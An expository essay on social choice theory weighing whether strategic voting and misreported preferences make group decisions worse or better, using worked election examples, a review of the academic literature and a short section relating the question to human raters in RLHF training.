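# Whether Strategic Reporting Makes Collective Decisions Worse or Better

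## Strategic reports, honest reports and how outcomes are judged

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Elections are the familiar case, but the same problem comes up when a city assigns school places from parents' lists, or when a company trains one AI system on the judgements of many people. In all of these, people state their preferences and a fixed procedure combines them, so anyone who understands the procedure may do better by misreporting their preferences. Political scientists call this strategic or tactical voting. Economists and computer scientists often call it manipulation, though Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use that word only as a technical term and accept that the behaviour need not be manipulative in the ordinary sense.

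Scholars disagree about whether strategic reporting damages the collective result. Some hold that it lets bad candidates win, while others argue that it is rational and can produce an outcome the group prefers. Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, described the question as unresolved and introduced it with an election small enough to check by hand.

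### Seven voters, three parties

Seven people choose between parties a, b and c under plurality rule. Each voter names one party, and the party with the most votes wins. The voters' true preferences are as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | b | a |

If all seven voters name their favourite party, a wins with three votes to two each for b and c. If the two b supporters, who like a least, name c instead, c wins by four votes to three. The b supporters then get their second choice instead of their last, the c supporters get their first, and the three a supporters get the party they like least. Compared with honest voting, four of the seven voters are better off and three are worse off.

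A strategic report is a preference stated for its effect on the outcome. A misreport is a stated preference that differs from the true one. The b supporters' votes for c were both strategic reports and misreports. The c supporters may have worked out that the b supporters would vote for c, and voted for c partly for that reason, in which case their reports were strategic but honest.

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of misreport, compromising and burying. The b supporters were compromising when they raised a less-liked option with a real chance above their favourite to stop something worse. Burying means ranking a strong rival below options the voter likes less, to help a favourite. It cannot work under plurality, which counts only the top choice, but it can under the Borda count. There, voters rank all m options, and a first place earns m−1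 points, a second m−2, and so on down to 0. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform* (Laiho, 2026) gives an example with three voters and options a, b, c and d. Two voters rank them a, b, c, d and the third ranks them b, a, c, d. Honest ballots give a 8 points and b 7. If the third voter moves a to last place by swapping it with d, a drops to 6 and b wins with 7.

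Whether a misreport helps the people who make it can depend on what others report at the same time. In the example with seven voters, the b supporters stopped a by naming c. The c supporters could instead have named b, which would have won by the same four votes to three. But if both pairs had switched at once, the count would have returned to three, two and two, and a would have won.

### Which outcome was best?

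One way to judge the result is to compare the parties two at a time, using voters' true preferences. Party b beats a by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a one-to-one majority comparison. Party a loses to both rivals by 4 to 3, which makes it the Condorcet loser, yet honest plurality voting elected it. The misreport changed the winner from a to c, but b still lost.

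These comparisons ignore how strongly voters prefer one option to another. The utilitarian standard assigns a number, or utility, to how good each outcome would be for each voter, and the best option is the one with the highest sum. The rankings above do not determine these utilities. The table below shows three invented sets, on a scale from 0 to 10, that all fit the same seven rankings. Each cell lists the utilities of a, b and c, in that order.

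| Case | Each a supporter | Each b supporter | Each c supporter | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the a supporters care much | 10, 2, 0 | 7, 10, 9 | 7, 9, 10 | 58, 44, 38 |
| The a supporters hardly mind who wins | 10, 9, 8 | 0, 10, 9 | 0, 9, 10 | 30, 65, 62 |
| The c supporters see little good in b | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 9 | 0, 1, 10 | 30, 25, 38 |

When only a's supporters care much about the outcome, the misreport cuts total welfare from 58 to 38, even though most voters gain from it. When a's supporters care little, the same misreport more than doubles the total, though b would have produced a slightly higher one. With the last set of numbers, c has the highest total, so the misreport elects the utilitarian winner rather than the Condorcet winner.

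Many social choice theorists refuse to use such numbers. Kenneth Arrow, whose work in 1951 founded the modern field, argued that nobody can observe utilities, let alone compare one person's with another's. Demeze and colleagues similarly assume that only the order of preferences is meaningful, so they count gainers and losers instead. In three-candidate plurality elections, they put the gainers at between half and two-thirds of voters once a strategic result is stable. But this count leaves out how much each person gains or loses, so by that measure the misreport is the same modest improvement in every row of the table.

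Using only rankings does not remove the disagreement either. For these seven voters, the Borda count agrees with the majority comparisons, giving 9 points to b and 6 each to a and c. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an election with good arguments for each of two candidates, and traces the debate over such cases to Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century founders of voting theory.

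Researchers who evaluate a voting rule over many elections usually report one of two rates. Condorcet efficiency is how often the rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Utilitarian efficiency is how often it elects the option with the highest sum of utilities. A finding that strategic voting raises one rate does not show that it raises the other.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

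A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that such a rule is nearly impossible, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. The theorem covers any rule that picks exactly one winner from three or more options without using chance, accepts every possible ranking from every voter, and lets each option win for at least some combination of ballots. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, or there is some combination of true preferences at which some voter can get a better result by misreporting.

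Gibbard derived this from a broader result about games. Only trivial procedures can guarantee every participant a dominant strategy, meaning one move that is best whatever the others do. The result applies to any form of ballot, not only ranked ones, so under any nontrivial voting procedure someone will sometimes need to guess how others are voting.

The theorem shows that a profitable misreport exists in some situation, but not how often one does. Laiho notes that if all voters share a favourite, nobody has a reason to misreport under any rule that respects unanimity. Even the Borda count, which the three-voter case showed can be manipulated, gives the seven voters no such reason. Their honest ballots elect b, and no voter or group of like-minded voters can improve on that by misranking. If all three a supporters bury b, for instance, c wins with 9 points, the result they like least.

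The theorem also concerns a single voter acting alone. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) distinguishes this from tactical voting as most people know it. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. None of them could have changed the result alone, so honest voting by everyone was almost certainly already an equilibrium, a set of reports that no single person can gain by changing. The seven-voter election is similar. If one b supporter switches to c, parties a and c tie at three votes, so unless the tie-break favours c, two b supporters must switch to change the winner. For that reason, much of the later literature, including Green-Armytage, studies groups who misreport together.

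The gain in the theorem is a gain for the person misreporting, judged by that person's own preferences, and it doesn't imply that anyone else gains or loses. In the three-voter Borda case, one person gained, two lost, and the Condorcet winner, a, was defeated. In the seven-voter case, a majority gained and the Condorcet loser was defeated. Yet Dowding and van Hees found that few writers had asked whether manipulation is bad. Most had assumed it was and looked for ways to prevent it.

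### Worse than what?

A claim that strategic reporting makes decisions worse needs a benchmark, and the literature uses at least three, which are not always clearly labeled.

The narrowest comparison is between the strategic outcome and the honest outcome under the same rule. For the seven voters, the strategic outcome is c and the honest outcome is a, and a majority prefers c. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect of misreporting, because nothing else has changed.

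A more demanding benchmark is the best possible outcome by some chosen standard. If that standard is the Condorcet winner, c falls short, because five of the seven prefer b. Strategy is not responsible for the whole shortfall, since honest voting under plurality also failed to elect b and chose something worse by the same standard. A study that reports only the distance between strategic results and the optimum therefore mixes the harm done by misreporting with the harm done by the rule. Both benchmarks have been used to measure the "price of anarchy", the welfare lost at the worst equilibrium. Computer scientists measure it against an optimum, but Laiho describes studies of voting that measure it against the honest winner.

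The remaining benchmark is what a strategy-proof rule would have produced. This is the one that matters to somebody deciding whether to prevent misreporting, and it depends heavily on which strategy-proof rule is available. The seven voters' preferences happen to allow a good one. If the parties are placed on a line in the order a, b, c, every voter likes a party less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. For such "single-peaked" preferences, Conitzer and Walsh explain, a rule can order the voters by their favourites and elect the middle voter's favourite. Here the favourites run a, a, a, b, b, c, c, so b wins. Misreporting cannot help a supporter of a, who could shift the middle only by naming a party on the far side of it, which would move the result further from a. The rule is strategy-proof and always elects the Condorcet winner, but only when preferences are single-peaked,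 which no designer can ensure.

Without that restriction, the theorem leaves mainly rules that use chance, and a second theorem of Gibbard's, from 1977, severely limits those. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules in which either a single voter's ballot decides or only two options can win. One such rule draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. With the seven voters, it would elect a with probability 3/7, and b and c with probability 2/7 each. Another draws two parties at random and holds a majority vote between them, which would elect b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3.

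Whether the random ballot beats strategic plurality depends again on how much voters care who wins. When a's supporters hardly mind, the random ballot gives an expected total of about 49, below the 62 that voters reached by misreporting. When only a's supporters care much, it gives about 48, above the 38 from misreporting.

The revelation principle is a standard argument that a procedure can encourage honesty without making outcomes worse. In the rough form that Conitzer and Walsh give it, the principle holds that for any procedure with a good equilibrium, there is another with the same outcomes in which people state their preferences directly and have no incentive to misstate them. But honesty in this second procedure is best only on average, given what each person believes about the others. Someone who learned how the others had actually reported might still regret being honest, so the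 principle does not get around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It also assumes that people have unlimited ability to calculate.

### Preferences as training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI on people's comparisons of its answers. The developer samples two or more answers to a prompt from the model, and people mark which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a score, to these preferences and trains the AI to produce answers that score highly.

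The third step does the combining. In the usual version, which An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, set out, the reward model treats the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as a function of the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If four people in seven prefer one answer and three the other, with no other data, the best-fitting gap is about 0.29. You can't tell from that number who the three were or how much they minded. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the AI on the comparisons directly, but An and Du point out that these also compress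 many people's judgements into one system's behaviour.

The principals of a shared AI are the people whose preferences it should serve jointly. When they disagree, no single person's wishes can be the goal. The AI should instead aim at the aggregate target, which is the result the intended rule would give if it combined everyone's true preferences. One candidate is the utilitarian yardstick, the highest average reward across all the kinds of people the system serves. Another is a Condorcet-style target, the answer that a majority would prefer to each alternative. The table of utilities shows how much these two targets can differ.

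A misreport here is a rater marking as better the answer they like less. As in an election, judging its effect requires keeping the benchmarks separate, because the rule inside the fitting step may not be the rule anyone intended. An and Du review results showing that the standard fit behaves like a Borda count when raters disagree, and few developers chose that on purpose. Honest comparisons can therefore already leave the AI some way from its aggregate target, and a misreport may move it closer or further away.

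## The case that strategic reporting makes outcomes worse

One of the best-known complaints about strategic voting comes from Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson sat on his college's governing body and wrote pamphlets on how its members should choose between several options. *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues* (1876) considers a voter who wants A to win but must first vote between B and C. Some people Dodgson knew thought the voter had to support whichever of the two they preferred, while others thought the voter could choose whichever helped A. Dodgson thought the second practice made an election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of what the electors want, and that the majority should decide elections rather than the most skilled players.

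Dodgson also explained that a voter facing two options they don't want can help their favourite by voting against the more popular one. An option that would have beaten every rival may then lose one comparison. This can create a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and give the voter's favourite another chance to win.

When the seven voters choose between parties a, b and c, one dishonest vote is enough to eliminate the Condorcet winner. If everyone votes honestly, b beats a by 4 to 3 and also beats c. If one c supporter instead votes for a over b, a beats b by 4 to 3. Because b still beats c and c still beats a, this creates a cycle with no Condorcet winner. Dodgson's procedure would then call for more debate, and if the cycle persisted, the committee would elect nobody.

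If all seven voters follow Dodgson's advice, the result is worse. The c supporters back a against b, the most popular party. The b supporters back a against c, because c is more popular than a. Party a, the Condorcet loser, then beats both rivals by 5 to 2, which looks like a clear victory. This case contradicts Dodgson's belief that such tactics must end in a cycle, but it confirms his fear that they could hide the majority's wish.

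Dodgson did not think anyone could prevent strategic votes. He published the tactic so that everyone would know it, and proposed holding the first round on paper so that voters would know less about each other's choices and have less reason to misreport their own. Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, notes that Dodgson was writing for small committees of colleagues, where strategy was a limited concern. Large elections with more at stake give people stronger reasons to vote strategically.

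### Efficient rules and inefficient results

Dodgson judged outcomes by majority preference. The economist Salvador Barberà was concerned with a less disputed standard, efficiency. An outcome is inefficient if there is another that everyone prefers. In *Strategyproof Social Choice*, a survey of the field, Barberà (2011) wrote that among the effects of manipulation "the possible loss of efficiency is particularly worrisome". A rule that always picks an efficient option when voters report their true preferences may pick an inefficient one when they don't, because it can rule out an option as inefficient only if every ballot ranks the same alternative above it.

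*Robustness against inefficient manipulation* (Baharad and Neeman, 2007) gives an example under plurality in which misreporting leads to an option that all three voters like less than another.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | d | c |
| 2 | c | a | b | d |
| 3 | d | c | a | b |

A fixed tie-break favours b over c, c over a, and a over d. Honest votes produce a three-way tie between a, c and d, which c wins, and c is voter 1's worst result. Voter 1 cannot get a elected, but voting for b instead creates a tie between b, c and d, which b wins. The misreport is sensible for voter 1, yet all three voters would rather have had a than b.

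The example needs that lopsided tie-break. Baharad and Neeman proved that nobody can profitably manipulate plurality into an inefficient result if each tied option is equally likely to win. The same is true, whatever the tie-break, of every points rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place, including the Borda count. To see why, suppose that everyone prefers a to b and that honest ballots elect c. Each person who misreports can put only a limited number of points between two options. If a group cannot raise a's score above c's, it cannot raise b's above c's either, because everyone outside the group gave b fewer points than a. And if the group could elect a, it would have no reason to elect b instead.

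Other rules are vulnerable to strategic reporting even when ties are broken fairly. Simpson's rule elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. In another of Baharad and Neeman's examples, b, c and d tie under this rule, and one voter can bring a into the tie by misreporting their preferences, although everyone prefers d to a. The voter gains if they like a nearly as much as d and like b and c much less.

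The loss Barberà describes is therefore real, but many common rules allow it in its strict form only in special circumstances. Baharad and Neeman's proof of this assumes that one group misreports while everyone else is honest, so it doesn't cover cases where several groups misreport at once.

More often, a misreport makes some people better off and others worse off. Green-Armytage gives an example under the Borda count. Forty voters rank the candidates A, B, C and sixty rank them B, A, C. Honest ballots give B 160 points and A 140. If the forty bury B by ranking it last, B falls to 120 and A wins, although B is the first choice of 60% of voters. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) expected that successful burying would generally reduce utilitarian efficiency and that compromising could raise or lower it, but they did not measure either effect.

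### Satterthwaite's five objections

Strategic reporting can do harm besides producing a bad winner. Dowding and van Hees found only one writer, Mark Satterthwaite, who had explained what is wrong with manipulation without appealing to dishonesty. According to their summary, Satterthwaite's doctoral thesis, *The existence of a strategy proof voting procedure* (1973), makes five objections to manipulation, each of which implies something researchers could look for.

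**Unequal skill.** Everyone has one vote, but people who understand the rule can use theirs more effectively. If so, informed voters should misreport more often than uninformed voters with the same preferences, and get results they like better. Teaching everyone the rule should narrow the gap. Economists have looked for this pattern among families who apply for school places without understanding the procedure. Skill is not the only source of advantage. Among the seven voters, once the other four unite behind c, the three supporters of a cannot get a better result by voting differently.

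The inefficiency argument is that strategic reporting wastes effort. To misreport well, voters must find out what others prefer, and Satterthwaite thought that committees would work on tactics when they should be discussing the decision. If so, spending on polls and tactical advice should be higher under rules that reward strategy than under rules where honesty is safe. Such a difference would show that strategic reporting adds costs, but not that the money is wasted, because voters may learn something useful in the process, as Dowding and van Hees argue.

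Voters have a reason to conceal or fake their preferences before a vote if others can exploit what they know about them. In *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations*, Blin and Satterthwaite (1977) proved that under every nondictatorial voting procedure, a voter's best choice can depend on beliefs about other voters' preferences. One voter can therefore influence another's vote by misleading them. For instance, supporters of *a* could announce that they will vote for *b*. Supporters of *b* would then see no need to compromise, and *a* would win with three votes. If such deception is common, what people tell pollsters should differ from how they vote, and the false answers should help their own side. Dowding and van Hees knew of no evidence that Bush supporters had posed as Gore or Nader supporters in 2000, though some had helped Nader get onto state ballots.

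A legislator may vote for an amendment they dislike because they expect it to sink the whole bill. This makes it hard to tell from the voting record whether the legislator shared their constituents' views. If this objection is right, votes on amendments should match a legislator's speeches and later conduct less closely than final yes-or-no votes do, because legislators gain nothing by misreporting in a final vote.

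**Randomness.** When people base their votes on guesses about how others will vote, the outcome depends on those guesses as well as on what people want. Two electorates with the same preferences but different polls could choose different winners. For example, the seven voters can elect any of the three parties, depending on which pairs compromise.

Green-Armytage describes a similar problem under approval voting, where each voter approves as many candidates as they like and the one with the most approvals wins. Of 100 voters, 40 approve only A. The other 60 would honestly approve both B and C, but 35 of them prefer B and 25 prefer C. If everyone votes honestly, B and C tie with 60 approvals each. A single voter can then make their favourite win by withdrawing approval from their second choice, so both groups have a reason to do this. If all 60 do, A wins with 40 approvals to B's 35 and C's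 25, even though 60% of voters like A least.

Dowding and van Hees reject most of Satterthwaite's case but concede that randomness is perhaps the strongest of the five objections. The political scientist William Riker took a related argument further, claiming that because every voting rule is open to manipulation, nobody can be sure that a given result was not manipulated, so all election results are "arbitrary" as statements of what the people want. That conclusion goes well beyond the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which does not establish how often anyone can gain by misreporting.

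### Gains now, losses later

A misreport can improve the election in which it occurs and still do damage over time. Green-Armytage begins with 100 voters under plurality rule.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | A | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 15 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 to B's 40. If C's supporters vote for B instead, B wins with 55. Since B is the Condorcet winner, strategic voting seems to improve the outcome here.

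Compromising does harm when it becomes a habit. It works best when a large group agrees in advance on one candidate, so groups form parties and hold primaries. Once one party has the support of nearly half the electorate, its opponents must combine or lose. Plurality elections therefore tend to become contests between two parties, a pattern that political scientists call Duverger's law. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman argue that voters may then never elect a better candidate from a third party, and that politicians in office have less reason to perform well because they expect less competition.

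An invented example shows how the habit can block a better challenger. Suppose that some years later 100 voters have the following preferences.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Habitual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | A | C | B | A |
| 29 | B | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | A | B | A |
| 20 | C | B | A | B |

C would now win an honest plurality vote with 40 votes, and would beat A by 69 to 31 and B by 71 to 29 head to head. But C's supporters still believe that only A and B can win, so they vote as usual for whichever of the two they prefer. A wins by 51 to 49, and C receives no votes. No single voter can improve on this, because switching back to C only takes a vote from the major party they prefer. At least 34 of the 40 would have to switch together for C to win, and the published result doesn't show them that the others exist.

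It is harder to say how often this happens. In earlier simulations, Green-Armytage found plurality especially prone to compromising and to candidates withdrawing in order to change the winner, both of which push towards two parties. But simulations of single elections cannot measure what a country loses over decades. That would require a comparison with the same country under plurality with honest voters, which nobody can observe. Honest voting under plurality also has drawbacks. It elected the Condorcet loser in the seven-voter election, and would do so again whenever a majority split its vote in the same way. Even less is known about habitual burying, because the most widely used rules for electing a single winner give voters no reason to do it.

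### What the record leaves out

Strategic reporting can also hide what voters want, as C's invisible supporters show. People use election results to decide which parties to fund, which policies to adopt and who deserves a place in a debate. Green-Armytage warns of "garbage in, garbage out" in a later paper. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman argue that misreporting makes a vote less useful for communicating what the public wants and makes its outcome less legitimate.

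This harm can occur even when the winner improves. In the seven-voter election, after b's supporters switch, c has four votes, a has three and b has none. A majority prefers c to a, which would have won under honest voting. But anyone planning the next election from those totals would drop b, the party that would beat either rival head to head. The honest count, with three votes for a and two each for b and c, also failed to identify b as the Condorcet winner, but it did show that b had support. In RLHF the record is the training data, so a false entry directly affects what the AI learns.

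A false record does less damage when people can consult other evidence. Surveys and second-choice questions can reveal support that doesn't show up in plurality ballots, unless respondents have reason to misreport there too. If the objection is right, errors should therefore be largest where ballots are the only evidence and people take them at face value.

### Who loses?

None of these arguments shows that misreporting usually leads to a worse winner. People misreport to benefit themselves, and the result may help or hurt everyone else. In an early draft of their paper, Demeze and colleagues observed that many people believe misreporting generally makes outcomes worse, but that this is hard to establish formally. They wrote that without a stated measure of welfare, one could not expect to say much about whether strategic outcomes are better or worse than honest ones.

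The pessimists' own count of winners and losers gives their case only limited support. The finding that at most half of voters lose under plurality also holds for the Borda count in large electorates, provided that the strategic result is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. A manipulation can hurt more than half of voters when others have not yet responded to it. In the three-voter Borda election, where one voter buried a to elect b, the other two lost. But either of them could have made a the winner again by moving b to last place, which would have left b with 5 points and a with 6.

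Strategic voting can do more harm under antiplurality, where each person votes against one option and the option with the fewest such votes wins. With three options, Demeze and colleagues found that a stable strategic result can benefit everyone, or leave up to two-thirds of voters worse off than honest voting would have. That maximum share rises with the number of options, reaching nine in ten voters when there are ten options.

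## The case that strategic reporting does no harm or helps

When critics pointed out that voters could exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, Borda answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men". Dowding and van Hees quote this as an example of the sincerity argument, which holds that manipulation is wrong because people claim preferences they do not have. They also answer five objections from Satterthwaite. They group these as the transparency argument because each involves voters or observers not knowing enough about what people want.

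### Voting for the best available option

Dowding and van Hees deny that a Nader supporter who voted for Gore in 2000 was insincere. If someone who prefers champagne can only afford beer, nobody accuses them of faking a taste for beer. The Nader supporter was in a similar position, except that other voters had put their favourite out of reach.

They call this sincere manipulation. Suppose everyone outside a group reports honestly. The group manipulates sincerely if its members can elect some option y by each moving y to the top of their true ranking, if they all prefer y to the result of honest reporting, and if they could not get any other result that they all prefer to y. The two b supporters who elected c in the seven-voter election did this.

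In their example of insincere manipulation, a committee of four keeps the status quo, x, unless another option has more first-place rankings than any rival.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | y | z | x |
| j | x | y | z |
| k | z | x | y |
| l | z | y | x |

If everyone is honest, z wins with two first places, and z is j's last choice. To get x, j names y instead, which ties y and z at two and leaves x in place.

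Dowding and van Hees call a rule immune to insincere manipulation if any group that can manipulate it can also do so sincerely. They prove that a rule is immune exactly when it is "top-monotonic", meaning that the current winner still wins if some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the options below it. To see why top-monotonic rules are immune, suppose a group can elect y by some misreport and cannot get anything its members all like better. If each member instead puts y first and ranks the rest honestly, y still wins because it was already winning under the misreport. The group has then manipulated the rule sincerely, by openly voting for the outcome it wanted.

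Plurality passes this test. The committee's rule fails, because x wins when j names y but loses when j names x. The Borda count also fails, because the voter who buried a in the three-voter election already ranked b first and could help b only by ranking a lower. Compromising is therefore usually sincere in this sense, while burying is not.

This is a good answer to the charge of lying. Laiho also reports a point made by the political scientists Thomas Gschwend and Michael Meffert, that a typical ballot doesn't ask voters for their true preferences. That defence is weaker when the form does ask, as when a company asks a rater which of two answers is better. Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that some rules, such as approval voting, allow a voter more than one honest ballot. Someone who prefers B to C and C to A can approve B alone, or both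 B and C, without misstating that order.

But sincerity does not guarantee a good result. In Baharad and Neeman's plurality example, voter 1 voted for b in order to elect b, which was as sincere as voting for Gore, but all three voters would have preferred a.

Wodak (2019), in *The Expressive Case against Plurality Rule*, raises a different challenge, arguing that voters don't control what their votes mean. Someone who signs a petition calling an official corrupt, just to impress colleagues, has still endorsed the accusation. Voters have an even harder time explaining their motives, because ballots are secret and officials publish only totals. Wodak imagines a school election in which 45 students support Eric, an extreme racist, 33 support Morris, a more moderate one, and 22 support Bayard, an anti-racist who cannot win. If Bayard's supporters vote for Morris, they stop Eric, but the published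 result shows 55 votes for Morris and none for Bayard.

Wodak would replace plurality with instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the one with the fewest first places drops out each round until someone has a majority. Morris would still beat Eric by 55 to 45, but the record would show Bayard's 22 first places. Yet instant-runoff voting is not top-monotonic, because extra first places for the winner can change who drops out and so elect someone else. Plurality therefore does better on Dowding and van Hees's test, because a group never has to vote for someone it doesn't want elected, but worse on Wodak's, because each voter can express a view only by naming one candidate.

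### Learning about other voters

Dowding and van Hees answer Satterthwaite mainly by arguing that the real problem is unequal information. To vote strategically, people need to understand the rule, know how they rank all the options and have a rough idea of what others want. They argue that such citizens are desirable in a democracy, and that the chance to gain from strategy encourages people to learn these things. They respond similarly to the charge of wasted effort, arguing that finding out what others want helps people realise that their first choice is hopeless and start forming coalitions.

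Laiho objects that this only moves the inequality to an earlier stage, since people with more time and money find it easier to learn, and cites research suggesting that richer and older voters are better placed to vote strategically. Conitzer and Walsh see the wasted effort as a collective problem, in which each voter gains by strategising but the group would do better if everyone stopped. Dowding and van Hees also offer no evidence that manipulable rules produce better-informed voters, and voters can learn from a poll which candidate to abandon without learning why anyone supports that candidate.

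Another complaint is that Nader's supporters in effect had two candidates, while Bush's and Gore's had one. Dowding and van Hees reply that equality means each person has one vote to use as they like. But a well-chosen misreport can have more influence than one honest vote. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this advantage by how many extra copies of an honest vote the lie is worth. In the three-voter Borda election, the third voter would have needed two extra honest ballots, three in all, to make b win outright without lying.

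They have a better answer to the worry about hidden preferences, which is that a strategy-proof rule might reduce such deception but would not end it. A majority vote between two candidates is strategy-proof, since nobody can gain by misreporting on the ballot. But Bush supporters could still pose as Gore supporters so that Gore's victory looked certain and some of his real supporters stayed home.

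Dowding and van Hees think constituents only need to know how their legislators vote. But a voting record can include votes for amendments meant to defeat a bill, which mislead anyone who takes them at face value. Constituents would have to rely on speeches and news reports to correct that impression.

Their answer is weakest on randomness, the objection they find most serious. They say that an unpredictable outcome gives people even more reason to learn about each other. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that everyone may know a third candidate is popular and still expect that candidate to do badly, because nobody knows that the others know. In the election where 40 supporters of C voted for A or B out of habit, a poll could have told them how many of them there were, but each would still have needed to believe that at least 33 others would act on the poll.

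Dowding and van Hees conclude that the possibility of manipulation is welcome, while accepting that manipulation may do serious harm in particular cases. MacIntyre (2002) goes further in *|n| cheers for democracy*, arguing that misrepresentation need never harm a majority and that democracy requires strategy. Łyżwa (2022), in *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections*, distinguishes a weak defence from a strong one. The weak defence is that strategic votes can be sincere. The strong defence is that voting is only a device for making decisions and carries no moral burden, and it draws on Riker's view that elections exist to keep officials under control. The strong defence would excuse burying as readily as compromising, but it gives no reason to expect good results from either.

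### Judging a rule by its results

Another defence is that honesty matters only as a means to good decisions, so a designer should judge each rule by the decisions it produces once people have responded to it. Even Conitzer and Walsh, who regard manipulation as a problem, note that when voters abandon a weak third party, plurality voting may elect the same winner as an honest vote followed by a runoff.

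Strategic voting can even be better for everyone. Dowding and van Hees cite the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who showed in 1977 that this can happen when a committee votes proposals up or down in sequence. In an invented example, a committee of three considers a, then b, then c, and adopts the first to win a majority. If none does, it adopts d.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
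|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 3 | c | a | d | b |

Suppose members support a proposal only if they like it more than everything still to come. Then a, b and c each get one vote, and the committee ends up with d. Members who look ahead can see that c will lose to d, and that b will therefore lose too, because voters 1 and 3 prefer d to b. The first vote is effectively a choice between a and d. All three prefer a, so it passes unanimously.

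Conitzer and Walsh cite 2004 work by Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, which found that in some settings a procedure that does not reward honesty does at least as well as any that does, and strictly better when people cannot work out their best misreport. These settings are exceptions to the usual argument for honest procedures, the revelation principle, according to which they can achieve equally good outcomes without misreporting.

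Judging voting rules by their results can also count against a rule that looks ideal in theory. If voters score every option and the highest total wins, honest scores elect the utilitarian winner. But Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, notes that few theorists trust this rule to do so in practice, because it is so easy to manipulate.

Laiho raises a fairness problem. If a rule works well because some people misreport, people who are honest on principle may be worse off as a result, and a higher total for the group does not compensate them.

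### Lehtinen's critique of social choice theory

Lehtinen takes the focus on results furthest, arguing that social choice theorists evaluate the wrong thing. They typically list conditions that a good rule should satisfy and check which rules satisfy them, assuming that everyone votes honestly. Lehtinen calls a rule studied this way an aggregation rule, which turns true preferences directly into an outcome. What people actually use is a voting rule:

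outcome = V(ω(b, U))

Here U is the voters' utilities and b is their beliefs about the election. The function ω describes how they turn these into ballots, and V counts the ballots.

Any condition that distinguishes one common aggregation rule from another can fail once voters are strategic. For example, Dodgson's head-to-head procedure satisfies the condition of electing the Condorcet winner when votes are honest, and plurality does not. But one false vote out of seven was enough to stop Dodgson's procedure from electing b. Lehtinen concludes that a rule that satisfies a condition in theory will not necessarily violate it less often in practice than a rule that does not. Although every rule can fail, some may still fail less often than others.

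Lehtinen would instead judge each rule by how often it elects the utilitarian winner. Arrow objected to comparing different people's utilities. Lehtinen replies that such comparisons concern the voters, not the rule, so a researcher who tests every rule with the same utilities favours none of them. But this does not show which utilities real voters have. For the seven voters, the switch to c was harmful under one set of utilities and beneficial under another.

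Lehtinen's simulations suggest that strategic voting usually helps, because options with broad support attract more strategic votes than options with fervent supporters but many opponents. If that holds for real elections, strategy-proofness would be a defect. Lehtinen assumes that strength of preference matters and that the best option is the one with the highest total utility across voters, so the argument will not persuade anyone who rejects either.

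### What could replace strategic voting?

Handby, in *Normative Assessments of Strategic Voting*, argues that judgments of strategic voting should consider the possible remedies, because calling it harmful implies that someone should try to reduce it. In Wodak's school election, instant-runoff voting would produce the same winner and a more accurate record, so the compromise under plurality looks harmful. If the only alternative to plurality were a random ballot, the seven voters could do better by misreporting, at least when a's supporters care little who wins.

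A rule that is harder to manipulate may not be an improvement. Laiho describes a 2024 study by Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki in which strategic voting slightly improved outcomes under plurality and slightly worsened them under instant-runoff voting. Reformers also need to say what they want to prevent. Wollesen (2025), in *Descriptive assumptions and normative justifications in social choice theory*, argues that people may accept the same formal requirement for very different reasons, and that those reasons affect whether it suits a particular decision. For example, measuring how much influence a lie gives one voter helps assess equality, but not whether the group gets a worse result.

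### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people respond to one another's misreports. Critics often count the damage before anyone has responded, while defenders look at what happens afterwards. In Baharad and Neeman's example, voter 1's misreport elected b, but voter 3 could then have switched from d to c and restored the winner under honest voting.

If people do respond, they may settle on different equilibria, just as the seven voters could settle on any of their three parties. Defenders of strategic reporting therefore need some reason to expect a good equilibrium.

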